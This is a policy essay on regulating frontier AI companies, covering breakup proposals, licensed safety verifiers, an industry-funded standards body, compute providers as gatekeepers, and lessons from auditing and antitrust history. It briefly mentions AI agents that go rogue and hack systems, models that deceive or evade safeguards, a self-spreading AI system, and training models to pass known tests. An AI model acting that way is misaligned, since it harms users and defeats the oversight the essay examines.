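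Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Every charter would need renewal after ten years, so the government could regularly reconsider a company's position, but the largest companies would have a reason to spend the decade lobbying the members of Congress who will vote on renewal. The threshold is also low. It is based on a company's value, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule starts at $1 billion of research spending in a single year, so Congress could end up voting on companies far from the frontier.

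Much of the framework consists of conduct rules, some of them stricter than those in the bills now before Congress:

- **Approval before release.** Developers would have to show in isolated government facilities that high-risk systems are safe, and get federal approval before releasing them.
- **Personal responsibility.** Executives would sign safety and compliance certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury.
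- **Shutdown.** Companies would have to maintain an emergency shutdown mechanism that federal safety inspectors could trigger by direct order.

Her office's announcement, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Swenson, 2026), adds that existing federal, state and local laws would stay in force. Companies that refuse the terms, break them or endanger the public would have to shut down. This penalty is much heavier than California's $1 million maximum, although a government might hesitate to use it against a company whose models run in hospitals and banks.

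Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework leaves the term "AI company" undefined and doesn't spell out what its limits would mean for companies organized in different ways. This omission matters more than it would in a disclosure law, because the definition determines who has to sell a business. A bank that adapts an open model for its own call center could count as an AI company under a broad definition, and the framework would then forbid it from being both a bank and an AI company. Nimbus might avoid the rule under a narrow definition by calling its model a feature of its cloud.

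Drafting a good definition will be difficult. Khan recounts that the FCC first separated telephone service from data processing, found that this distinction failed, and had to replace it with one between "basic" and "enhanced" services. She expects any separation of new technologies to need similar revision. Congress would therefore probably have to let the charter authority adjust the definition, which would make the ban harder to administer than its supporters hope.

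On December 1, an interviewer asked Jayapal, whose district includes Amazon's headquarters, whether Amazon Web Services would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems. She said it would, according to Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*.

### Other places to cut

Two advocacy groups that campaign against concentrated corporate power have proposed different ways to split the industry. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several forms of separation without combining them into a single plan. Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) would separate cloud computing from the largest "gatekeeper" platforms, which other businesses depend on to reach customers. Amazon is a useful case for comparing the proposals because it has a store,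 a cloud, its own chips, its own models and a stake in Anthropic.

| Proposal | What it would separate | What it would mean for Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Narechania and Sitaraman | Clouds from models and applications | The cloud and the Nova models need different owners; the chips can stay with the cloud |
| Jayapal's charter framework | AI infrastructure from AI systems; AI companies from search, social media, retail and other sectors | It must choose between its cloud and its AI systems; an AI business could not stay with the store |
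| AI Now Institute, first option | Cloud companies from foundation models (large general-purpose models) | It could keep the cloud and the store but not Nova |
| AI Now, second option | Big Tech companies from their clouds | The cloud leaves Amazon, possibly taking Nova with it |
| AI Now, third option | Foundation-model companies from other AI markets | Nova could not share an owner with Amazon's other AI businesses |
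| AI Now, fourth option | Chip designers from investments in AI developers | It might have to sell its stake in Anthropic |
| AI Now, fifth option | Big Tech companies from energy companies and data centers | It would have to sell its data centers |
| Open Markets Institute | Clouds from the largest gatekeeper platforms | The cloud needs a different owner from the store |

*Proposed separations, applied to Amazon.*

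A breakup of Amazon could therefore leave the conflict between its cloud and its models in place. If the cloud business and Nova were spun off together, the new company would still sell computing power to Nova's competitors. The Open Markets Institute would address this partly through conduct rules that regulate the cloud as a public utility and ban discrimination by gatekeeper platforms. Its later brief, *AI and Market Concentration*, also calls for fair, transparent and non-discriminatory access to cloud services. The 2023 report goes further on partnerships and proposes reversing the mergers and investments through which the gatekeepers have tried to control AI development.

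Senator Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would also require some companies to separate their AI business. Those companies would not owe the bill's tax until they had separated.

### How market structure could make AI less safe

Most arguments for these splits concern competition. Fair access to computing power and room for new companies would matter just as much if every AI model were harmless. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman observes that the debate over AI regulation has largely been about safety and argues that market structure will also shape innovation and progress.

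Concentrated power raises both competition and safety concerns. If a few companies control very capable AI, they can overcharge their customers and may also become too powerful for a government to hold to account. AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* puts this concern first and describes investment in AI as a way of hoarding power, partly by controlling access to infrastructure. Resilience is also a safety argument, but it is mostly about supply. Sitaraman warns that a war or a storm could cut off the supply of chips because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture. Separating cloud providers from model developers would not reduce TSMC's dominance.

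Jayapal makes the stronger claim that market structure is one of the things that make AI dangerous. Her announcement describes the largest companies as caught in a "race to the bottom." In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she argues that they design chatbots for engagement over safety because they profit from people's attention and data. They also build AI into the internet platforms that everyone uses, which makes it hard for worried customers to go elsewhere. Fines come after the harm has spread and don't deter more of it. She argues that separation would reduce the largest companies' market power and let more responsible models emerge.

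Brookings' *From Open Internet to Open Intelligence* gives a similar history of the online platforms, which favored openness while growing, closed their systems once dominant, and left the public to deal with lost privacy, misinformation and harm to children. This history makes Jayapal's account plausible, since a company whose users can't leave has less to lose from treating them badly. But it doesn't show that owning a cloud made the difference.

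Her opening example illustrates the gap. A 19-year-old student asked ChatGPT for advice about drugs. By her account, it gave him false and dangerous medical information, and he died after telling it he was having trouble breathing. OpenAI rents most of its computing power, so a ban on owning both infrastructure and AI systems would have changed little about how it designed ChatGPT. Testing before release might have caught the problem. The same goes for the AI agents that, as she writes, "go rogue and hack systems." Commercial pressure may explain why a company tested an agent too little, but owning data centers is not the only source of that pressure.

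Advocates have a better argument about politics. The quality of conduct rules depends on the legislature that writes them, and Narechania and Sitaraman expect large AI companies to use their wealth to delay or weaken regulation. Jayapal's office similarly complains that lobbyists stall bills on single issues. Smaller companies might have less influence, which could let stricter conduct rules pass. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most or all of their computing power, and both have still pressed Congress for federal rules on their own terms. Separating clouds from models would leave the two companies about as rich as before, and perhaps richer if it weakened Google.

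The two halves of Jayapal's account are also in tension. More competition should help if users are trapped, because careful developers could win them over, but it could make things worse if developers are cutting corners to beat one another. A split that gave every developer equal access to computing power might add several companies to the race. Federal approval before release would restrain them, but the government could require that without splitting any company.

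## The case for separating the checker from the checked

Approval before release is only as reliable as the testing behind it, and the company that wants to release the model still does most of that testing. Under a third position, Nimbus could keep both its cloud and its model but could not judge the model's safety itself.

Supporters of this position disagree about who should do the checking instead. Members of Congress have mostly proposed government-licensed private auditors. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded standards body, and Heim and colleagues would give part of the job to compute providers. Under the White House accord, six companies are due to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

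### Licensed auditors

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in draft in June 2026, would create a class of AI auditors called independent verification organizations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, CAISI would license these verifiers, and every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain one. The verifier would check whether the developer follows its own safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. SB 53 has no equivalent of the second check. Audits would take place at least twice a year, and also whenever CAISI's director asked for one, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

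The sponsors want private companies to do this work because they are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same kinds of technology as the developers, according to a Q&A from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that the draft regulates procedure. Developers would have to show that they had identified and managed their risks, but the government would not tell them how to build a model. It is unclear whether that is enough when the risks are so hard to anticipate.

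The draft's successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is much more specific. The version Obernolte introduced in July defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. An outside auditor must check every year whether the developer follows its framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also have a licensed verifier continuously assess whether its precautions are adequate, including those for internal deployment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, puts roughly five companies in the top tier.

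The bill has some good protections against verifiers favoring the developers they check. Each verifier must report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for a gentler draft first. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the verifier has seven days to report it. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The Commerce Department would write conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers, and Congress's audit agency would report every year on how independent they are. For the simpler annual audit, the bill itself forbids the auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other, as well as any payment that depends on the result.

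But the developer still chooses the verifier and pays it. Each verifier would also propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a license. The standard is loose, since a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two verifiers could disagree in good faith about whether a model meets it, and a developer would have an obvious reason to hire the more lenient one.

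A verifier with fewer clients has a stronger financial reason to be lenient. Suppose a verifier has three clients that each pay it $20 million a year, and one of them, Nimbus, would move to a rival after a harsh report. An honest but harsh report would then cost the verifier $20 million a year. If it writes a lenient report and the government finds out, it loses its license and all $60 million. On money alone, leniency pays as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three. With thirty clients, the chance would have to be below one in thirty, but a market of five very large developers can't provide thirty such clients.

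The license is also most of what a verifier has to lose. Commerce must revoke it if models the verifier passed turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity has a practical justification, since few small firms would take the work if one mistake could cost them billions of dollars. But it also removes a threat that helps keep other auditors careful.

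The House sent the July bill to committee the day after its text was finished, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised version keeps the private verifiers.

### A standards body that the industry pays for

Hassabis published his plan on July 14, 2026, and modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe FINRA as an industry-funded, self-regulatory organization that oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and they can't switch to a more lenient equivalent.

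In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes a new body that would use benchmark scores to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers would at first share those models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.

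At first, the body would design its tests with the developers. Hassabis wants it to eventually write its own tests and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them without making it safer. That would take expensive staff and a lot of computing power, so he expects most of the money to come from industry. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if things became serious enough.

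A single body would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient verifier, but its funding could still cause problems. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so it doesn't depend much on any one broker's fees, whereas a handful of companies would provide most of the AI body's budget. During the voluntary phase, any of them could presumably stop paying or stop sharing models. Hassabis would put independent technical experts and people from the open-source community on the board. Fortune (2026) assumes that developers would have seats too, though it would matter how many.

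Fortune cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would supervise the new body. The SEC would have this role partly because it is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. Its staff are experts in securities, though, and might struggle to judge the quality of a test for whether a model helps with biological weapons. Hassabis would bring in other federal agencies and the national laboratories for tests that bear on national security.

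Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked for something tougher. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because a federal agency could block a model's release from the first day. *分散还是集中？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese news site Yicai, reports that Amodei has since spoken well of the FINRA idea too. It also reports that David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, expects any such scheme to produce long queues of models waiting for approval and suspects that large companies want rules they can dominate. He calls it a DMV for AI, after the American offices that issue driving licenses.

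Sacks's complaint about queues applies to every form of testing before release, and a fixed limit like Hassabis's 30 days partly answers it. Sacks's worry about capture is harder to dismiss for a body that depends on industry funding. Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). By October, VandeHei and Allen described a looser arrangement in which the companies regulate themselves, and potentially each other, outside formal government monitoring (*AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, 2026).

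### Compute providers as gatekeepers

A developer can keep an auditor out of a meeting, but it can't train a frontier model without an enormous number of chips. Heim and colleagues therefore see compute providers as natural intermediaries between developers and the government. They compare them to airlines, which have to check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding in certain cases, and to banks, which do something similar to stop money laundering. They propose four functions:

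- **Securing.** The provider protects its data centers so that thieves can't copy a model's weights or its training data, and so that an attack on a widely used model doesn't take down dozens of services that depend on it.
- **Record keeping.** The provider records who uses how much computing power. A regulator could use those records to look for training runs that a developer should have reported, or to trace a harmful system back to whoever built it.
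- **Verifying.** The provider checks who its customers are and whether what they told the government is true, for example about the size of a training run. It could also check that a model has any license it needs before hosting it.
- **Enforcing.** The provider refuses service to a developer without a license, or shuts down an AI system that is spreading from machine to machine like a computer worm.

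President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI started the record-keeping part by telling the government to make providers identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to American customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Providers would be better at reporting training runs than at judging safety, because they can measure a run but can't see whether the developer tested the resulting model. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such things without revealing anything else. Until then, a provider could tell a regulator that Nimbus trained a very large model in March, but someone else would have to find out whether the model was safe.

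The bigger problem is the providers' conflicts of interest. Google would have to report on its own model, Gemini, and cut it off if it broke the rules. A strict decision against Claude would lower the value of the stakes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold in Anthropic. SpaceX has the opposite incentive, because the power to suspend rule breakers would let it stop a training run by Anthropic, its customer and rival, in the name of safety.

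A government that wants cloud companies to act as gatekeepers has a safety reason, as well as a competition reason, to stop them from owning the developers they check. It would have to ban partial stakes as well as outright ownership, as Jayapal's framework would. Heim and colleagues propose extending the providers' duties to in-house computing, but Google would still be reporting on its own AI development.

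Even after a split, providers would have a conflict of interest, because a cloud company with no model of its own would still be reluctant to suspend a customer as large as Anthropic. This matters less for record keeping, because a regulator could compare a provider's records with its electricity use and chip purchases. Enforcement decisions require judgment, and the conflict there is severe enough that the government should probably make them and have the provider carry them out.

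### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to make an auditor honest comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Starting in the 1990s, the state required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured what came out of its chimneys and drains and reported the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

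For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the board to change this for some plants and compare them with the rest. From a sample of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly selected 233 for a new system that ran in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one.

The new system changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a friendly one. A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, meant to cover the cost of a proper audit and a modest profit. After the audits, engineers from independent technical colleges repeated some of the measurements at about a fifth of the plants, chosen at random. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

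The researchers also had measurements repeated at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but the true figure was 59 percent. Even if every reported violation was real, auditors reported only about 12 percent (7 ÷ 59) of the plants over the limit. The false readings tended to be just under the limit, which suggests that auditors deliberately wrote down numbers that would pass.

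Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, where doing so no longer lost them business. Gujarat's problem therefore came at least partly from the old system's incentives, not just from dishonest auditors.

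Plants under the new system also emitted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations averaged across pollutants. That is a moderate improvement relative to how much plants normally differ from one another, and most of it came from the worst polluters. Those plants had the most to lose once the board could see their real emissions, because it reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its water and electricity, for extreme violations. In 2015 the board adopted random assignment for the whole state.

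For AI, this is encouraging evidence that how auditors get and keep work affects how truthful their reports are and, through those reports, how the audited companies behave. But the treated plants got the lottery, the central fee, the repeat measurements and the bonus together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Gujarat also already had a numerical limit and a regulator willing to shut a plant down, both of which American AI law mostly lacks.

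### Financial auditing after Enron

Gujarat's reform changed who chose the auditors and who paid them. The United States changed neither when it reformed financial auditing. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to expose. The year before, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Critics argued that Andersen had audited Enron leniently to protect the consulting business.

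Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It bans audit firms from selling their audit clients most kinds of consulting, such as bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. It requires the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years. A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers whose figures are being checked, hires the auditor. A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the audit firms.

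The evidence that consulting fees biased audits is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found that companies that bought more of these services from their auditors showed more signs of manipulating their reported profits. Studies that looked for bias in other ways mostly didn't find it. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found that when companies were in financial distress, auditors with large consulting fees were no less willing to warn that the client might fail. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, found that fees for computer systems or internal auditing, two of the services Congress banned, did not consistently predict whether a company would later have to correct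 its accounts.

These studies compare clients that paid their auditor a lot for consulting with clients that paid a little. Every company in them also chose its auditor and paid for the audit, so none of the studies could measure the effect of that arrangement, which is what the Gujarat experiment changed. They therefore don't show that auditors are indifferent to who pays them. Andersen's case also suggests that having many clients doesn't guarantee an auditor's independence. Enron provided less than 1 percent of the firm's revenue, and the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing Enron. But Enron was the main client of the partner who ran its audit, so his incentives were very different from the firm's.

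The evidence for re-checking is more favorable. Some foreign governments wouldn't let the oversight board inspect audit firms in their countries, even those auditing companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors who could expect an inspection with auditors who could not. Auditors who could expect one were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The countries differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it points in the same direction as Gujarat.

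Inspection has not made audits good. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. They choose riskier audits to review, so the average audit is presumably better. That is still a poor result after more than two decades of inspections and detailed standards, which AI verifiers would not have when they started.

### A regulator that promoted and a regulator that delegated

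A government checker can have conflicts of interest too. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, describe how the conflict between these roles became acute in the early 1970s over emergency cooling, the system meant to stop a reactor core from melting if it loses its normal water supply. Some experts at the commission and its laboratories doubted that the system would work. Public hearings revealed their doubts and badly damaged trust in the commission. The division that developed new reactors also controlled much of the money for safety research.

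In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had its own research office, and development to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Most of the regulatory staff moved to the new commission. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that the old promotional attitude had survived the split and that the regulator had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

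Nobody knows what the old commission would have done in the same years, so it would be too harsh to call the split a failure. The new regulator could use its research office to question the industry's figures. But four years under a new name had not changed how its staff thought, and the larger reforms came after the accident. The US government also split its offshore drilling regulator after the 2010 BP spill. Nuclear plant operators set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, later in the year of the nuclear accident. They had good reason to take it seriously, because an accident at one plant could shut down the whole industry and because a federal regulator backed it. Hassabis's proposed body would need similar backing.

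The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the work on its behalf. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all of it in-house would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. For decades, flying grew steadily safer while this arrangement was in place. In 2009 the FAA moved Boeing to a version in which the company picked, paid and supervised the employees who certified its aircraft.

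Boeing then developed the 737 MAX. To make it handle like older 737s, engineers added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor. Boeing wanted airlines to switch pilots to the new plane without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required any. Bad sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

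The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, traced part of the failure to the Boeing employees who represented the FAA inside the company. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several of the FAA's representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

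The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor, so bringing all the work back into the agency would not have solved everything. Congress kept delegation but tightened it. Under a 2020 law, the FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with them.

### Who chooses, who pays and who re-checks

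These cases involve very different kinds of work, but we can compare how each checker got its job and who watched it afterwards.

| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who re-checks its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditors, old system | The plant | The plant | Nobody, as a rule |
| Gujarat auditors, new system | A lottery | A central pool | Independent engineers, at random |
| US financial auditors since 2002 | The client's independent directors | The client | A public oversight board |
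| US nuclear regulator | The law | Mostly the plants, through compulsory fees | Its inspector general and Congress |
| Boeing's certification staff before 2020 | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA, for part of the work |
| FRONTIER Act verifiers (July text) | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The Commerce Department, when it sees a need |
| Hassabis's standards body | No choice; one body for all | Mostly the industry | A federal agency |
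| Compute providers | The developer, when it picks a cloud | The developer, as a customer | A regulator |

*How eight checkers get their work, their money and their supervision.*

Who controls a regulator's money seems to matter more than where it comes from. Nuclear plants pay most of their regulator's budget, but Congress requires the fees, and a plant can't withhold them after a bad inspection. Hassabis's plan could work the same way if Congress made the companies' contributions compulsory. If they stayed voluntary, the body would have to request the next year's money from companies it had just failed.

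The main weakness of licensed verifiers is that the developer chooses them. It could keep rehiring one it found easy to deal with, as Gujarat's plants did. The simplest fix is to have the Commerce Department assign verifiers and pay them from a fund. This would not be a huge change, since the Great American AI Act draft would already have let CAISI collect fees from large developers. Assigning a new verifier by lottery every year would probably go too far, because a frontier developer is much harder to understand than a plant's emissions, and each new verifier would need months to learn its systems. It would also spread the company's secrets among more people. A fixed term of several years, which the developer could neither extend nor cut short, would keep most of the benefit.

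The FRONTIER Act's provision for re-checking is better than it first appears. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. But the bill doesn't require a different verifier to do it, and the department would have to suspect something first. In Gujarat, by contrast, engineers re-checked auditors' work at random, and every auditor knew this could happen.

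Random re-checks would suit some of the work very well. A second team can run the same hacking test on the same model, probably more easily than an engineer can return to a factory. But a judgment that benefits outweigh catastrophic risks can't be repeated in the same way, and a lenient verifier could always say that it had weighed them differently. More precise standards would therefore make verifiers more honest as well as making developers safer.

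Boeing's case shows that a checker also has to learn what the company already knows, a condition the table leaves out. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would make them disclose any limits on that access in their reports. This would improve on voluntary arrangements such as METR's reviews of Anthropic, in which the outside group sees what the company agrees to show it. But the verifier would still have to find the one worrying test among thousands of ordinary ones, unless an employee points it out.

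The government evaluators in the SAFE AI draft would have no commercial clients, so the draft does best on choice and payment. But all three leading bills put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which is also responsible for helping American companies grow and sell abroad. This conflict is the same kind as the Atomic Energy Commission's, though less stark. A Commerce Secretary who had been promoting American AI to foreign buyers might find it awkward to block the best-selling model.

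## How much monitoring each approach needs

One of the main arguments for structural separation is that it is easier to police than conduct rules. American courts have supervised large communications and technology companies under both approaches, so we can check this claim against a fair amount of experience.

### Microsoft, 1998 to 2011

In May 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its monopoly in PC operating systems. Microsoft had restricted what PC makers could do with Windows and had made deals that kept out Netscape's competing browser. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled against the company and in June 2000 ordered it to split in two, with Windows in one company and most of its other software in the other.

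In 2001, an appeals court upheld part of the ruling but threw out the breakup. The United States District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2008) recounts the appeals court's three reasons. Jackson had not held a hearing on disputed facts about the remedy, he had not explained how the breakup would achieve its aims, and the appeals court had rejected so many of his findings against Microsoft that the remedy had to be decided again.

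Another judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, took on that job. The Justice Department and about half of the states settled with Microsoft. The other states argued for tougher terms in a 32-day hearing but got nearly the same ones. From November 2002, Microsoft could not punish PC makers for installing competing software. It also had to license its communications protocols, the rules by which a Windows PC exchanges data with a Microsoft server, so that other companies' servers could work equally well with Windows. The judgments were to last five years, because the judge doubted that anyone in 2002 could design a remedy to suit the software industry of 2012.

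A technical committee of three independent software experts, paid for by Microsoft, investigated complaints and advised the governments. Microsoft also had an internal compliance officer. The states that had refused to settle didn't want a technical committee, but they later hired their own expert to work alongside it. All the parties reported to the judge every six months at first, and later about every three months.

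Much of this went well. Concerns came up under almost every provision, but the parties negotiated a solution each time. Before Windows Vista went on sale, the committee's work also led Microsoft to change how the system handled default programs. The judge called the committee one of the most successful parts of the judgments.

Microsoft had to have usable documentation of the protocols ready by February 2003, and it assigned ten technical writers to the job. By early 2004 the governments were hearing complaints that the result was incomplete. A first big revision was still inadequate, and a second project ran so late that the committee took over part of Microsoft's share of the work. Errors accumulated faster than Microsoft could fix them, so in May 2006 it stopped correcting them one at a time and began rewriting much of the documentation. In February 2007 it discovered protocols that it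 had left out altogether, and the parties brought in two consulting firms to verify Microsoft's own check.

| Date | People working on the documentation | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| July 2003 | 10 | 5,000 pages; four companies had licenses |
| March 2006 | About 83 | Microsoft was falling behind on reported errors |
| May 2006 | More than 210 | The rewrite began |
| January 2008 | About 630 | More than 900 known problems in the new version |
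| April 2011 | More than 400 | Nearly finished; 49 companies had licenses |

*Microsoft's staff and contractors on the protocol documentation. Some worked on it part-time, and the last two figures include work for European regulators.*

In January 2008 the judge wrote that "practically speaking, Microsoft has never complied" with the protocol requirement. She blamed the company for the delay, although it had cooperated at each stage, and noted that the governments and the committee had found most of the problems. No court formally found a violation, because the parties always negotiated and nobody asked for such a finding.

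The same ruling extended the states' judgments to November 2009. A further 18-month extension followed, to give the protocol licensing a full opportunity to succeed, according to a filing in *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2009). In December 2010 the committee was still finding far more errors than anyone had expected, and 6,018 remained open at year's end. Microsoft and the committee had resolved nearly all of them by April, according to the Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2011). The governments then let the judgments expire on May 12, 2011, after eight and a half years.

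Nobody published a total cost for this work. If the 630 people working on the documentation in January 2008 spent half their time on it and each cost Microsoft $150,000 a year, the total was about $47 million a year (630 × 0.5 × $150,000). The monitors probably cost much less. In a parallel European case, Microsoft had to pay a monitoring trustee £250,000 a year plus running costs, according to Computer Weekly's *IT expert in Microsoft monopoly case faces £2.5m legal fight*. Most of the burden in the US case therefore fell on the company that had broken the law, which is easier to defend than a burden on taxpayers.

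Judge Jackson's plan to break up Microsoft would not have prevented the trouble over protocols, because it would have left the PC and server versions of Windows in the same company. That company would have had the same reason to keep its protocols from other server makers, and someone would still have had to make it write them down. This weakens the case as evidence that conduct rules fail, though supporters of separation often treat it as proof.

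The Microsoft case helps show which conduct rules are hard to monitor. A PC maker knows if Microsoft has punished it for installing a rival's browser, but experts took years to determine whether thousands of pages of protocol documentation were complete. Duties on AI developers vary in the same way. Judging whether a developer tested a model well enough is like judging that documentation. It may be even harder, because companies that tried to use Microsoft's documentation found the gaps and complained, while nobody outside an AI developer is trying to build a product on its safety tests.

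### Google's two cases

Google has recently avoided two breakups. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled a year earlier that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. He ordered Google to share some of its search index and data about users' behavior with qualified competitors, and a technical committee helps the government enforce the order for six years. Google can't sign exclusive deals to be the default search engine on a phone or browser, but it can still pay to be the default. Vaheesan (2026) points out in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion for this in 2022. Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government, thinks Mehta should have banned the payments.

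A data-sharing duty requires someone to check both that Google hands over the right data and that the recipients protect it, since it comes from people's searches. From January 2027, search engines that license Google's data in the European Union will have to pass external audits. DuckDuckGo, a small competitor, has asked who will check the figures that Google reports about its own costs and filtering (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

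More than a year after Mehta's ruling, Google and the government still disagree about what it requires. Google complains that the government's proposed measures go beyond the order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). Both sides have appealed, and the government wants to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). They jointly asked the appeals court for a hearing as soon as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

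The second case concerns advertising on websites. Google owns both AdX, an exchange where advertisers bid for space, and DFP, the software that publishers use to sell that space. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally required publishers to use DFP to get access to AdX. The Justice Department and 17 states asked her to make Google sell both businesses, but in September 2026 she refused.

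Google must instead make the two products work with competing ones, share data with competitors and stop favoring itself in bidding, according to the Department of Justice (2026). A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance for six years. The government had asked for fifteen. Six years may be too short, because Microsoft took longer than that to document its protocols.

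Montoya (2026) criticizes the decision in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. The government had presented evidence that Google invented a new way to favor itself each time it dropped an old one, and that it had violated orders from foreign authorities over the same practices. Brinkema gave this evidence little weight and rejected almost all of the proposed protections against retaliation. That rejection could make monitoring harder, because a publisher that depends on Google for its income may hesitate to report it.

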